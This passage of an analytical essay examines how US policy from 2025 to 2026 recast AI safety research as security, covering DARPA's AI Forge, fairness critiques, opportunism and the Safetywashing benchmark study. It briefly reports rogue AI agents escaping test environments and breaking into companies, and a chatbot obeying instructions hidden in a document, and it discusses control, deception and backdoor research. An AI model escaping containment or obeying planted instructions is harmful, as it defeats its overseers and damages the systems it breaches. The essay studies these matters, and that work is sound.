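The May wording comes from the notice in which NIST (2026) renamed the consortium, and the October wording comes from the page where NIST invites new members. The skills listed on that page include "Super Intelligence security vulnerabilities", explainability, interpretability and economic analysis, but still not safety, responsibility or fairness.

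It is hard to tell how much the consortium's work has changed. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so there is little to compare with the new programme. NIST said some earlier work would continue, and it restarted a task group on chemical and biological security.

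None of the new names contains the word "security". That emphasis is easier to see in what the agencies chose to work on.

### Artificial intelligence becomes "Super Intelligence"

The October wording follows an executive order from late September 2026, in which Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in everything except statutory documents. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI for the new term, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so the new term also applies to ordinary software such as spam filters.

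Calling AI "superintelligence" is a clear case of relabelling, and it can mislead anyone who counts keywords. A search of federal documents from late 2026 would find frequent references to superintelligence, often where officials mean ordinary machine learning. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

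### The AI Action Plan treats robustness and fairness differently

In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its risk management framework. That framework supplies the official list of what makes AI trustworthy. On 23 July, Trump also signed an order that barred federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the order counted DEI and critical race theory as examples of such bias and called them "an existential threat to reliable AI". Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* objects that this itself sounds like censorship from the top.

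The plan did support other parts of trustworthy ML, recommending a new programme, led by DARPA with CAISI and the NSF, to advance interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Robustness and fairness researchers had shared that umbrella term for years, but the government now wanted to fund work on robustness and delete some of the vocabulary used in fairness research.

Measuring "ideological bias", or whether a model treats political views unequally, is technically similar to measuring whether it treats demographic groups unequally, and a fairness researcher could probably adapt the same experiments. But the research would then be about the opinions a chatbot expresses, and a study of whether a risk score harms Black defendants would not obviously count as work on ideological bias.

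### AI Forge and its 15 challenges

DARPA and the NSF launched the recommended programme, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026. DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), argues that private industry neglects many national security problems because solving them has no immediate commercial use. The programme is supposed to fill that gap by giving university teams money and access to frontier AI companies' computing and models.

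The agenda came largely from outside universities. In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other government representatives. They agreed on 15 research challenges, which DARPA plans to revise every six months. There are five in each of three "thrusts":

- *AI interpretability*, which DARPA wants to take beyond explanations in routine settings, so that the people operating a system can anticipate its failures.
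- *AI control*, which DARPA defines as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent".
- *Adversarial robustness*, which DARPA extends to attackers that are themselves AI systems.

DARPA's definition of control is very close to the usual definition of alignment. The thrust also covers control in the narrower sense common among safety researchers, which is containing a model that may be misaligned.

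DARPA's guide for university applicants, *AI Forge*, never uses the word "safety", although one passage mentions "unsafe" use of tools. Much of it would still be familiar to readers of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" or the 2021 ML safety agenda.

| Topic in earlier research | Where it appears in the AI Forge guide |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking and distributional shift | "Failures of intent", in which training captures the wrong goal or a learned goal fails in a new situation |
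| Scalable oversight | Judging AI-run science when the AI surpasses human experts |
| Backdoors | Resilience to compromised training data |
| Deception by models | Tests for "deception and goal drift", under the heading of mission assurance |
| Rare but severe events | Estimates of "rare but catastrophic failures", to support decisions about deployment |
| Unlearning | Removing an enemy's malicious inputs from a system that keeps learning |

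The guide uses the word "misalignment" and refers to "rogue behavior" by an AI scientist. One of its stated aims is to prepare for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". Five years earlier, Hendrycks had mostly kept this concern about loss of control in the background when writing for academics. DARPA could present it to them quite openly, at least as a military problem.

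The guide's assumptions show the change of purpose more clearly. In the challenge on systems that keep learning after deployment, DARPA states that the operational benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to deal with the weaknesses that continued learning creates. A safety researcher might first ask whether anyone should deploy such a system. NSF likewise describes AI Forge as a way to speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies.

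Unlearning had already moved from privacy to safety research, and it now has a third purpose as a defence against poisoned data. The introduction mentions privacy, but the clearest example in the challenges concerns an AI agent that leaks information between classification levels.

### The money and the conditions

In its request for information, DARPA described one-year projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more, and expected to make several awards a year. The first round was capped lower, at $1.5 million per project, including overhead but not computing, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which operates the programme's online platform.

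AI Forge has the same $1.5 million ceiling as a large project in the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which could last four years, so it offers up to four times as much per year. But a professor has to spend the money in 12 months. On the earlier assumptions of 55 percent overhead and $50,000 per doctoral student, $1.5 million would leave about $968,000, enough for 19 student-years, but a doctorate takes longer than one year. The short deadline therefore favours groups that already have staff and results in the area. AI Forge is probably better suited to getting an existing robustness lab to apply its work to defence than to turning a fairness lab into a robustness lab.

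Because of the national security purpose, only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part, but every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification and identity documents and get approval before the pitch stage. Many doctoral students in US machine learning labs are foreign citizens, so these rules matter more to a professor than whether the call is for "safety" or "security". The research is not classified, and DARPA wants teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences.

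In late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 institutions participating in AI Forge and no active projects. DARPA does not seem to have announced any awards by early December, so for now the program is better evidence of what the government wants to fund than of what it has funded.

### What universities did

DARPA received responses to its request for information from nearly 130 universities within about three weeks of the launch. Even ten awards a year would reach fewer than 8 percent of them. The list of respondents includes Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and UC Santa Cruz, where professors had received Open Philanthropy's robustness grants, but Stanford was not on it in August. Each university submitted a single response, so the list doesn't show which labs were interested. It also doesn't show whether any missing university refused to take part.

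In an internal notice titled *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, CU Boulder asked interested faculty to choose the thrusts their work supported and to summarise their achievements in those areas in no more than 250 words. The university was asking professors to sort their past work into the government's categories, but the notice doesn't show that anyone had to stretch a description to make it fit.

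Many researchers wouldn't have needed to change their terms. A professor who had attacked image classifiers since 2015 could write "adversarial robustness", which had always been the field's name for itself and was close to the wording of DARPA's 2019 programme on deception. Researchers who had switched to "alignment" or "safety" after 2022 were in an awkward position. They could offer the same work under "control" or "interpretability", drawing heavily on the guide's language. It is reasonable to infer that some did, but confirming it would require comparing the same group's proposals from before and after March 2025.

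Outside federal applications, "safety" remained in use, for example in the University of Virginia's fellowship announcement and AISec's call for papers, both from 2026. Researchers have also been slow to adopt "Super Intelligence", and a project whose acronym depends on the letters "AI" is harder to rename than a press release is to reword. Giella found that the Department of Energy used "Super Intelligence" when announcing new science awards, while half of the 12 listed projects from its Office of Science still had "AI" in their titles or descriptions.

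Fairness researchers risked losing their grants, which was more serious than a change of name. In April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including grants on DEI and misinformation. Many of the cancelled grants were for science education, so the total is a poor measure of the effect on fairness research in machine learning. Still, a professor proposing new work on racial bias had an obvious reason to describe it differently or apply to another funder.

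### What kept its place and what lost it

| Subject | Federal treatment since 2025 |
|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | A thrust of AI Forge |
| Interpretability | A thrust of AI Forge, and a skill NIST seeks for its consortium |
| Misalignment | Part of AI Forge, mainly under "control" |
| Chemical and biological risks | NIST restarted a task group |
| Privacy | Still a concern, often as the protection of sensitive information |
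| Misinformation | The Action Plan told NIST to remove it from the risk framework, but a NIST task group still studies it |
| Discrimination | NIST removed "AI fairness" from its agreement, and the Action Plan targeted references to DEI |
| Tracing and labelling AI-made content | NIST removed it from the agreement |

A subject's chances after the policy change seem to have depended on whether officials could connect it to defence or intelligence. For example, NIST runs its task group on misinformation with IARPA, under the name Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. NIST's description of the group lists misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, but not discrimination, despite the group's name. The goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. A study of how chatbots mislead voters would fit that purpose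 poorly, even though it might use many of the same tests.

Adversarial robustness has benefited from the change since 2023. The NSF had excluded protection against adversaries from its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program when "safety" was the favoured term. AI Forge makes such protection one of three priorities.

### Is "security" a better label?

One argument for the change is that "safety" had become too broad to guide a programme. A funder that asks for safety research may get proposals on hate speech, drones and superintelligence. In a security programme, researchers can start by specifying what an adversary knows and can do. This approach suits the robustness thrust better than AI Forge as a whole, because a model can learn the wrong goal without an adversary. Under the definitions that Lin and colleagues proposed, much of the control thrust would be safety research. AI Forge has a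 clear customer, the defence and intelligence agencies, but its research topics are nearly as mixed as before.

The political argument is stronger. When the AI Safety Institute seemed likely to lose staff in February 2025, its defenders were already talking about security. Green-Lowe told Fortune (2025) that the expected cuts would leave the country less able to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI, at an "immense" cost to national security. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called cuts at NIST a gift to China. They were presumably trying to persuade an administration that cared little for "safety". The Action Plan suggests that this approach could work, because it endorsed research on interpretability, control and robustness five months later.

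A former senior Commerce official quoted in Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) thought that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might not matter much in the short term, but that losing sight of what the most powerful models could do would be worse. By that standard, the government's record is mixed. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities in August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. An agent that breaks into a company against its developer's wishes is a safety problem by almost anyone's definition, and testing hacking skill is relevant to that problem. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework in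 September, so outside researchers could not check whether it dealt with why an agent would break into a company.

The main criticism is that the new framing leaves out harms to people that don't threaten the state. The hospital chatbot described earlier, for example, underestimates heart attacks in women and obeys instructions hidden in a document. A team could adapt its work on the hidden instructions for AI Forge by testing a military medical system. The chatbot's error with women has no obvious place among the 15 challenges, unless the team could present it as a general failure of reliability. Supporters can answer that no programme has to cover everything and that DARPA exists to serve defence. That answer is fair for DARPA, but the NSF and NIST have wider responsibilities, and NIST removed fairness from an agreement that used to include it.

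The new vocabulary may not last. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has promised that from 2027 Congress won't use "SI" for AI in general. California researchers who deal with both the state and federal governments may already need to use two names for the same subject.

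## Objections from fairness and privacy researchers

In 2025 NIST deleted "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the same research agreement, although researchers in the two fields had been arguing publicly for two years. Many fairness researchers think AI safety has grown to their detriment or on the wrong terms. Privacy researchers don't necessarily share their objections. Some of these objections are much stronger than others, so they are worth testing separately.

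### Distraction from present harm

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited research including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Three days later the paper's listed authors, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-made media, but objected that it ignored harms already under way. They named the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, synthetic media that reproduce oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

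Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, and her co-authors call it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" in a statement quoted by Axbom (2023). Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". After the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, a Scientific American article made a similar case, pointing to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care.

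Some people worried about extinction rank it above present harms. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Fairness researchers had reason to worry about how someone with that view would divide a budget. But the objection holds only if concern about catastrophe also takes talent, money or attention away from present harms.

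The paper counts show little sign that safety crowded out ethics research. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025 and roughly kept their share of the total, while safety papers grew faster. The three ethics venues' share of ethics papers fell from 40 percent in 2020–22 to 32 percent in 2023–25, so ethics researchers did not withdraw to their own conferences. But ethics might have grown even faster without safety, and paper counts don't measure what ministers and journalists pay attention to.

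The objection that AI safety takes money from work on present harms is strongest against companies. Lazar and Nelson (2023) wrote in *AI safety on whose terms?* that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. That looks like a shift of money from one to the other, though technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time. The objection is weaker against foundations. Open Philanthropy also funded malaria prevention, so money it withheld from AI safety would not obviously have gone to fairness research. The clearest recent funding loss for fairness researchers came from a federal government that also disfavored the word "safety".

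People who fear catastrophe can also reply that it wouldn't spare the vulnerable. If AI helped somebody start a pandemic, the death rate would probably be highest among people with the least access to doctors and vaccines. This is a good answer to the suggestion that only the privileged have reason to care about such risks. But it doesn't show that the risks are likely, which Gebru and her co-authors doubted, and it doesn't justify neglecting people wrongly arrested because of face recognition errors.

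### Who decides what counts as safety

Another complaint is that a small, well-connected group sets the terms of debate about AI. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. It begins with an imaginary computer science student at a US university who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the community's forums. Eventually she realises that the people who shaped her career are also shaping what companies, academics and governments think about AI.

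Ahmed and colleagues studied how this community sustains itself through forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Lazar and Nelson focused on the technical agenda that prevailed as a result, which they thought was inadequate. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. The sharpest objection came from *The Siren Song of AI Safety* in Tech Policy Press, which asked whether AI safety is a community rather than a concept.

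This community has clearly influenced funding, through Open Philanthropy's grants and the 2022 ML Safety workshop's prizes for writing about existential risk. Company policy also supports the complaint. AI developers publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities in a model would oblige them to act. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no threshold for a model that treats racial groups unequally. The two exceptions they found are Nvidia's framework, which requires an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

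The complaint that a small community directs safety research fits academic work less well. Most of the growth in safety papers came from people with no detected link to established safety organisations or funders, and hardly any of the papers were mainly about the topics most closely related to catastrophe.

It is also hard to say whether the safety community is unusually closed, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that there has been little similar research on AI ethics. The ethics field has its own conferences and well-known names. Still, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk gave up some of academia's strengths, along with its baggage, when they built a separate intellectual world.

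### The argument from eugenics

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most hostile objection in 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents their paper as an explanation of how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism (the use of technology to enhance people), effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements continue the eugenics tradition, partly because they rely on its ideas about IQ, and that they combine the promise of a technological utopia with the threat of an apocalypse.

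Silva and Oduro extend this argument using the work of Sylvia Wynter, a Black studies theorist who argues that Western thought treats the prosperous white man as if he represented all of humanity. On this account, people call a harm a catastrophe if it would affect him, and bias if it mainly affects Black people.

Critics of the argument doubt that a label as broad as "TESCREAL" is useful. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* asks whether it tells us anything. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* argues that having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather doesn't make someone a eugenicist, and that two movements can share members without deserving the same criticism.

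That reply succeeds if the lineage is meant to prove safety researchers wrong, because whether a model can help somebody make a virus doesn't depend on who first worried about it. The lineage might still help explain why safety researchers overlook certain people, but the evidence for that has to come from what the researchers study. The lineage also fits most of the US groups in question badly. Adversarial robustness research grew out of attempts to get spam past filters. A robustness lab may have accepted money from effective altruists, but it did not get its methods or its original questions from them.

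### Testing models without studying people

Deborah Raji, Roel Dobbe and others argue that researchers can't find out how AI causes harm by examining models alone. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* points out that safety engineers have long taken social conditions into account, so the critics are partly asking AI safety researchers to work more like those in older safety fields.

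Testing a model can miss how people act on its output. A benchmark could show that the hospital chatbot discussed earlier underestimates heart attacks in women, but not whether nurses overrule the bad advice or whether women who get it stay at home.

Silva and Oduro recorded the kinds of method and evidence that appeared in each abstract.

| In the abstract | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
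| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Any mention of harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

These figures support the objection, but they also reflect somewhat poorly on the ethics side, where about one paper in twenty uses evidence from systems in use. The 77 papers that name Black communities did much better, with 19 percent drawing on systems in use and 21 percent on participants.

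Several papers in the collection found that toxicity filters and training meant to stop models from producing abuse harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A developer who checked only whether toxicity scores fell would have thought the filters were working.

The objection applies best to harms that depend on how people use a system. These include most of what fairness researchers study and probably some of what safety researchers study, such as overreliance on a chatbot's advice. The objection is weaker for biological weapons, where testing the model is the sensible first step because nobody should wait for evidence from real use to find out whether it helps with them.

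### What the figures on race can show

Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race, 6 of them only as a dataset label. None names Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva and Oduro conclude that AI safety does not address anti-Blackness. Their data come from international conferences, so the finding is about the field as a whole rather than US groups.

Part of the result follows from how they sorted the papers. Under their rules, a paper about racist answers from a chatbot counts as ethics unless it treats those answers mainly as a frontier safety problem, for instance by red-teaming the model. Most research on bias therefore could not count as safety. The gap between 11.3 and 77.8 percent also depends partly on this sorting, and on what they counted as harm to people. A general reference to "harmful content" did not count, and neither did catastrophic risk by itself, so an abstract about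 stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas could be recorded as mentioning no harm to anyone.

Silva and Oduro admit that the sorting decides part of the outcome, and offer three measures that they say do not depend on it.

Counting the safety papers that mention race only partly avoids the problem, because the rules had already moved many papers on race out of the safety group. The most telling figure comes from one safety topic, the evaluation of harm and trustworthiness, which explicitly includes biased outputs. None of its 91 papers discussed race substantially.

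The vocabulary of each abstract is a better measure, because the model recorded it regardless of the paper's class. Of 254 papers that focused on race, 245 described the racial harm in the language of ethics and only 3 used the language of safety, alone or alongside ethics. Even the papers on toxicity filters, which showed a safety measure hurting people, used the language of ethics. These results are good evidence that the two vocabularies are separate, but they also reflect what fairness researchers choose to call their work, since authors write their own abstracts.

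The place of publication is the measure least affected by definitions. The three ethics conferences published 2.5 percent of all the papers but 55 percent of those focused on race, compared with 76.5 percent and 12 percent for the four machine learning conferences.

Within ethics, papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69 a year and stayed at 5 to 7 percent of the total, so nothing here shows that safety pushed research on race aside. About one ethics paper in ten mentions race at all. Safety research, however, expanded enormously without taking up the subject. The share of safety papers that mention harm to people also barely changed, from 10.6 percent in 2020–22 to 11.3 percent in 2023–25.

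### Are ethics proposals too vague to build?

Safety researchers complain in turn that when ethics researchers ask for "justice" or "inclusivity", an engineer can't tell what to change in the model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument, and it has some merit. Dwork and colleagues found it hard to say which people count as similar, and some reasonable definitions of fairness conflict, so somebody has to choose between them before an engineer can start.

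However, many ethics proposals aren't instructions to engineers. Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to disclose their training data and model architectures, make it clear when media are synthetic, and answer for what their products do, all of which a legislature could write into law. The field also has plenty of people who can measure things, since more than two thirds of ethics papers use automated metrics. Safety researchers have the same difficulty when they try to define a harmful reply, which is why some robustness researchers were so unhappy with jailbreak benchmarks.

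### Problems the two fields share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the two fields should work together on particular problems without having to agree on philosophy. The language model they used classified few papers as engaging with the other field. Of those, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without working through the differences, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked or dismissed the other side.

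The hostile group included 1.48 percent of ethics papers and 0.34 percent of safety papers. Safety papers mentioned ethics more often (40 percent) than ethics papers mentioned safety (25 percent), but usually only in passing. Neither hostility nor passing mentions help much, though the hostile papers at least addressed the other side's arguments, for example by questioning whether AI systems work well enough for anyone to lose control of them.

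The sorting is somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate on how seriously a paper engaged with the other field (kappa of 0.48) and lower on how far it combined the two fields' ideas (0.38). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures aren't fully independent of the model.

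The fields overlapped most directly on human values. Safety researchers know how to train a chatbot's reward model on people's rankings, but someone has to choose those people. Ethics researchers have spent years asking whose values a system should follow and whether conflicting values can be combined into a single target. About a quarter of the papers that connected the fields dealt with reward models, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers.

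Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also recommend studying how safeguards interfere with one another, such as when toxicity filters interfere with fairness. This work would suit many US trustworthy-ML groups, which often have robustness and fairness researchers in the same building.

### Where privacy researchers stand

Privacy accounts for 949 of the 4,226 papers that Silva and Oduro classify as ethics, and for almost half of those at NeurIPS and ICML, although the critics often speak of "ethics" as one field. Silva and Oduro also split privacy research between ethics and safety. They count work on training models without exposing anyone's data as ethics and attacks that extract data from a language model as safety, so a researcher who did both would appear on both sides of the dispute.

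Privacy researchers may have less to complain about than fairness researchers, since safety researchers took up unlearning and memorisation but left most work on discrimination alone. Some privacy researchers clearly accept the concern about catastrophe, including Dawn Song and Norman Sadeh, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. *AI Risks* (2023), published on security and privacy expert Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, raises a milder version of the worry about distraction. It warns against letting nightmare scenarios "strategically distract from more immediate concerns", but also against dismissing them out of hand.

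Privacy and safety can also conflict technically. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof that learning that is both robust and private is harder than learning that is only one or the other. A group that moves from privacy to robustness may therefore have to give up some privacy to gain robustness, regardless of its views on extinction risk.

### What individual researchers did

Mitchell, Gebru and Bender rejected the catastrophic framing outright, but others with similar concerns did not. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, and Gebru both signed a statement against AI harms. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Nelson then endorsed a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention".

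Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 meeting between the two sides, which Nelson's co-author Seth Lazar helped to organise. The organisers kept the word "safety" and invited Shazeda Ahmed, one of its critics, to speak first. She described the safety community, and inclusion was a common theme of the discussion, according to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society.

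Aylin Caliskan, who studies bias, and Arvind Narayanan, who has worked on privacy and fairness, took grants from Schmidt Sciences' safety programme. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who works at Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind, has a grant from a different Schmidt Sciences programme and used it partly to study how the fields could cooperate. These researchers evidently thought they could pursue their own questions with this support, but accepting a grant is weak evidence that they share the funder's fears.

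Mírian Silva wrote most of the study of race during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and used it to criticise the safety field. Silva and Oduro warn against reading their results as a case for absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition counts work on bias as safety, but it would satisfy Silva and Oduro only if the field's methods and priorities changed too.

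## Whether the change is opportunistic and whether it blurs catastrophic risk

While fairness researchers criticize AI safety for what it leaves out, other critics make two separate charges about what the field now includes.

Critics who call the change opportunistic say that groups adopted the name "AI safety" to get money and attention. A separate criticism, made mostly by people worried about catastrophe, is that the enlarged field works on problems that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Either criticism can be true without the other, because researchers' motives don't determine whether their work reduces that risk. For example, a professor who sincerely fears extinction may spend years on work that does nothing to prevent it.

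### Signs of opportunism and signs of conviction

Researchers who adopt the AI safety label for gain can be expected to do so soon after funding appears, keep doing much the same research, and drop the label when funders lose interest. Sincere researchers can be expected to change what they study, make career sacrifices, and explain their reasons publicly. Most people have mixed motives, so real cases will probably show signs of both.

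The pursuit of funding does not explain the change well. Open Philanthropy was funding adversarial robustness as AI safety about three years before the number of safety papers surged, and few of the new papers had a detected link to established funders. The pursuit of public attention fits the timing better, since the surge came about a year after ChatGPT's release. But the timing can't distinguish researchers who turned to chatbots in 2023 to get noticed from those who did so because they had just realised how many people were using them.

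The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is the clearest case of work gaining a new label without changing much, though many of the engineers had already been using the word "safety" in their own sense.

Safety's share of papers at the big machine learning conferences rose in 2026, by the LessWrong count, even though the federal government had turned against the word "safety" in 2025. That rise doesn't rule out opportunism among US groups. The count is international, and private funders were spending more on safety than before, so an opportunist had reason to drop the label only in federal applications. A proper test would require private funding to fall too.

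### Researchers' own accounts

In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Nicholas Carlini (2025) describes his change of mind in unusual detail. He recalls a dinner that OpenAI held in 2019 to discuss GPT-2, an early language model. He went as Google's representative, to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did turn out to be harmless, but he now thinks he was "right for the wrong reasons", because the model was too incompetent to hurt anyone. This admission suggests that his change of mind was not opportunistic, since people rarely publicize their own bad arguments to win a grant.

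Carlini's research changed as well. He had spent almost all his time on adversarial examples, poisoned data and similar attacks, but in November 2025 he wrote in *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) that about half his time now went to risks he would once have called science fiction. He was measuring how well language models can carry out cyberattacks, and looking for ways to stop jailbreaks that might one day help someone make a biological weapon.

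His career move is harder to interpret. In *Career Update* (2025), Carlini explains that he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic mainly because DeepMind's leadership had made it too difficult to publish security research. He had also considered starting a security nonprofit, with several potential funders, and briefly a university post. He chose Anthropic because he could influence models before their release, because he thought himself better at technical work than at supervising, and because he could easily leave. None of this looks like much of a sacrifice, and he warns readers that he stands to gain financially if language models succeed. He had planned to stay for a year but seems to have stayed longer, since the AI blogger Simon Willison relayed a 2026 report that Carlini was meeting US officials alongside Anthropic colleagues.

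Carlini has worked in industry since finishing his doctorate, so he is an example of a robustness researcher who changed, but not of a US university group that did. Dawn Song of Berkeley is a closer example, and changed less abruptly. In the 2023 talk for FAR.AI, Song extended the idea of adversarial examples to chatbots and was still asking what an attacker could do to a system. Song's team had found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 under ordinary conditions but could be more vulnerable to attack, possibly because it was better at following instructions.

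Song also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, which suggests that this was more than relabelling, since such a prominent researcher hardly needed to sign it to get a grant. But the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, had supplied computing for an assessment of GPT models that Song co-wrote, so Song's belief in the risk is hard to separate entirely from the benefit of that support.

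凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon as head of the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on releasing new models. According to the report, he had not commented publicly on recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside computer systems. By contrast, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the committee that month, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and thought the industry was not on track to make it acceptable. The head of such a committee may have good reasons to keep quiet, so Kolter's silence is weak evidence of what he believes. His research did change direction, but only modestly, from adversarial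 robustness to jailbreaks.

Aleksander Madry of MIT received the largest of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants around 2021 and helped to organise a workshop on AI safety in 2024. In between, OpenAI put him in charge of Preparedness, a team set up to study catastrophic risks, before moving him to other research. He received the grant before he adopted the safety label, as one would expect if the change were opportunistic, but taking a job on catastrophic risks changed his work as well as its label.

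Some researchers don't want to work on AI safety at all. After Carlini gave a keynote at CRYPTO, a cryptography conference, a cryptographer asked why he was "trying to convince me to work on this AI safety problem". The questioner said that cryptographers hadn't made the problem, and wanted to get on with "nicely scoped math proofs". Carlini admitted that he had no great counterargument.

These cases suggest conviction more than opportunism, but they are a biased sample, because people who change their minds sometimes write essays about it and people who reword an abstract to suit a funder don't. Song, Kolter and Madry were also well enough known to get funding for their work under its old names. An untenured professor has more to gain from a fashionable label, and may be less willing to discuss that motive.

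### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Part of the dilution charge can be measured. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are safer or merely more capable. They define safetywashing as passing off research as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves everything else. They blame it on companies' public relations, researchers trying to please grantmakers, and the reputations of safety teams, whose work gets the label by default. They give no figures for how often each is the cause, so their explanation repeats the opportunism charge without adding evidence.

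Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, and Dan Hendrycks was a co-author. They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They put all the tests on the same scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that best separates the models. Each model then had one capabilities score:

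capabilities score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢ₁ is model i's rescaled result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. The resulting score alone accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models. A very small Qwen model scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

Ren and colleagues then ran the same models on safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between safety and capability. A correlation of 100 percent means that the models rank in the same order on both, and minus 100 percent means that the order is reversed. For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two US college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 percent.

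| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages; used in research on overseeing AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions; also used in oversight research | 77.7% |
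| AdvGLUE | Copes with typos and altered wording | 65.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists an automatic jailbreak | −28.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Doesn't fall back on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge that could help make a weapon | −87.5% |

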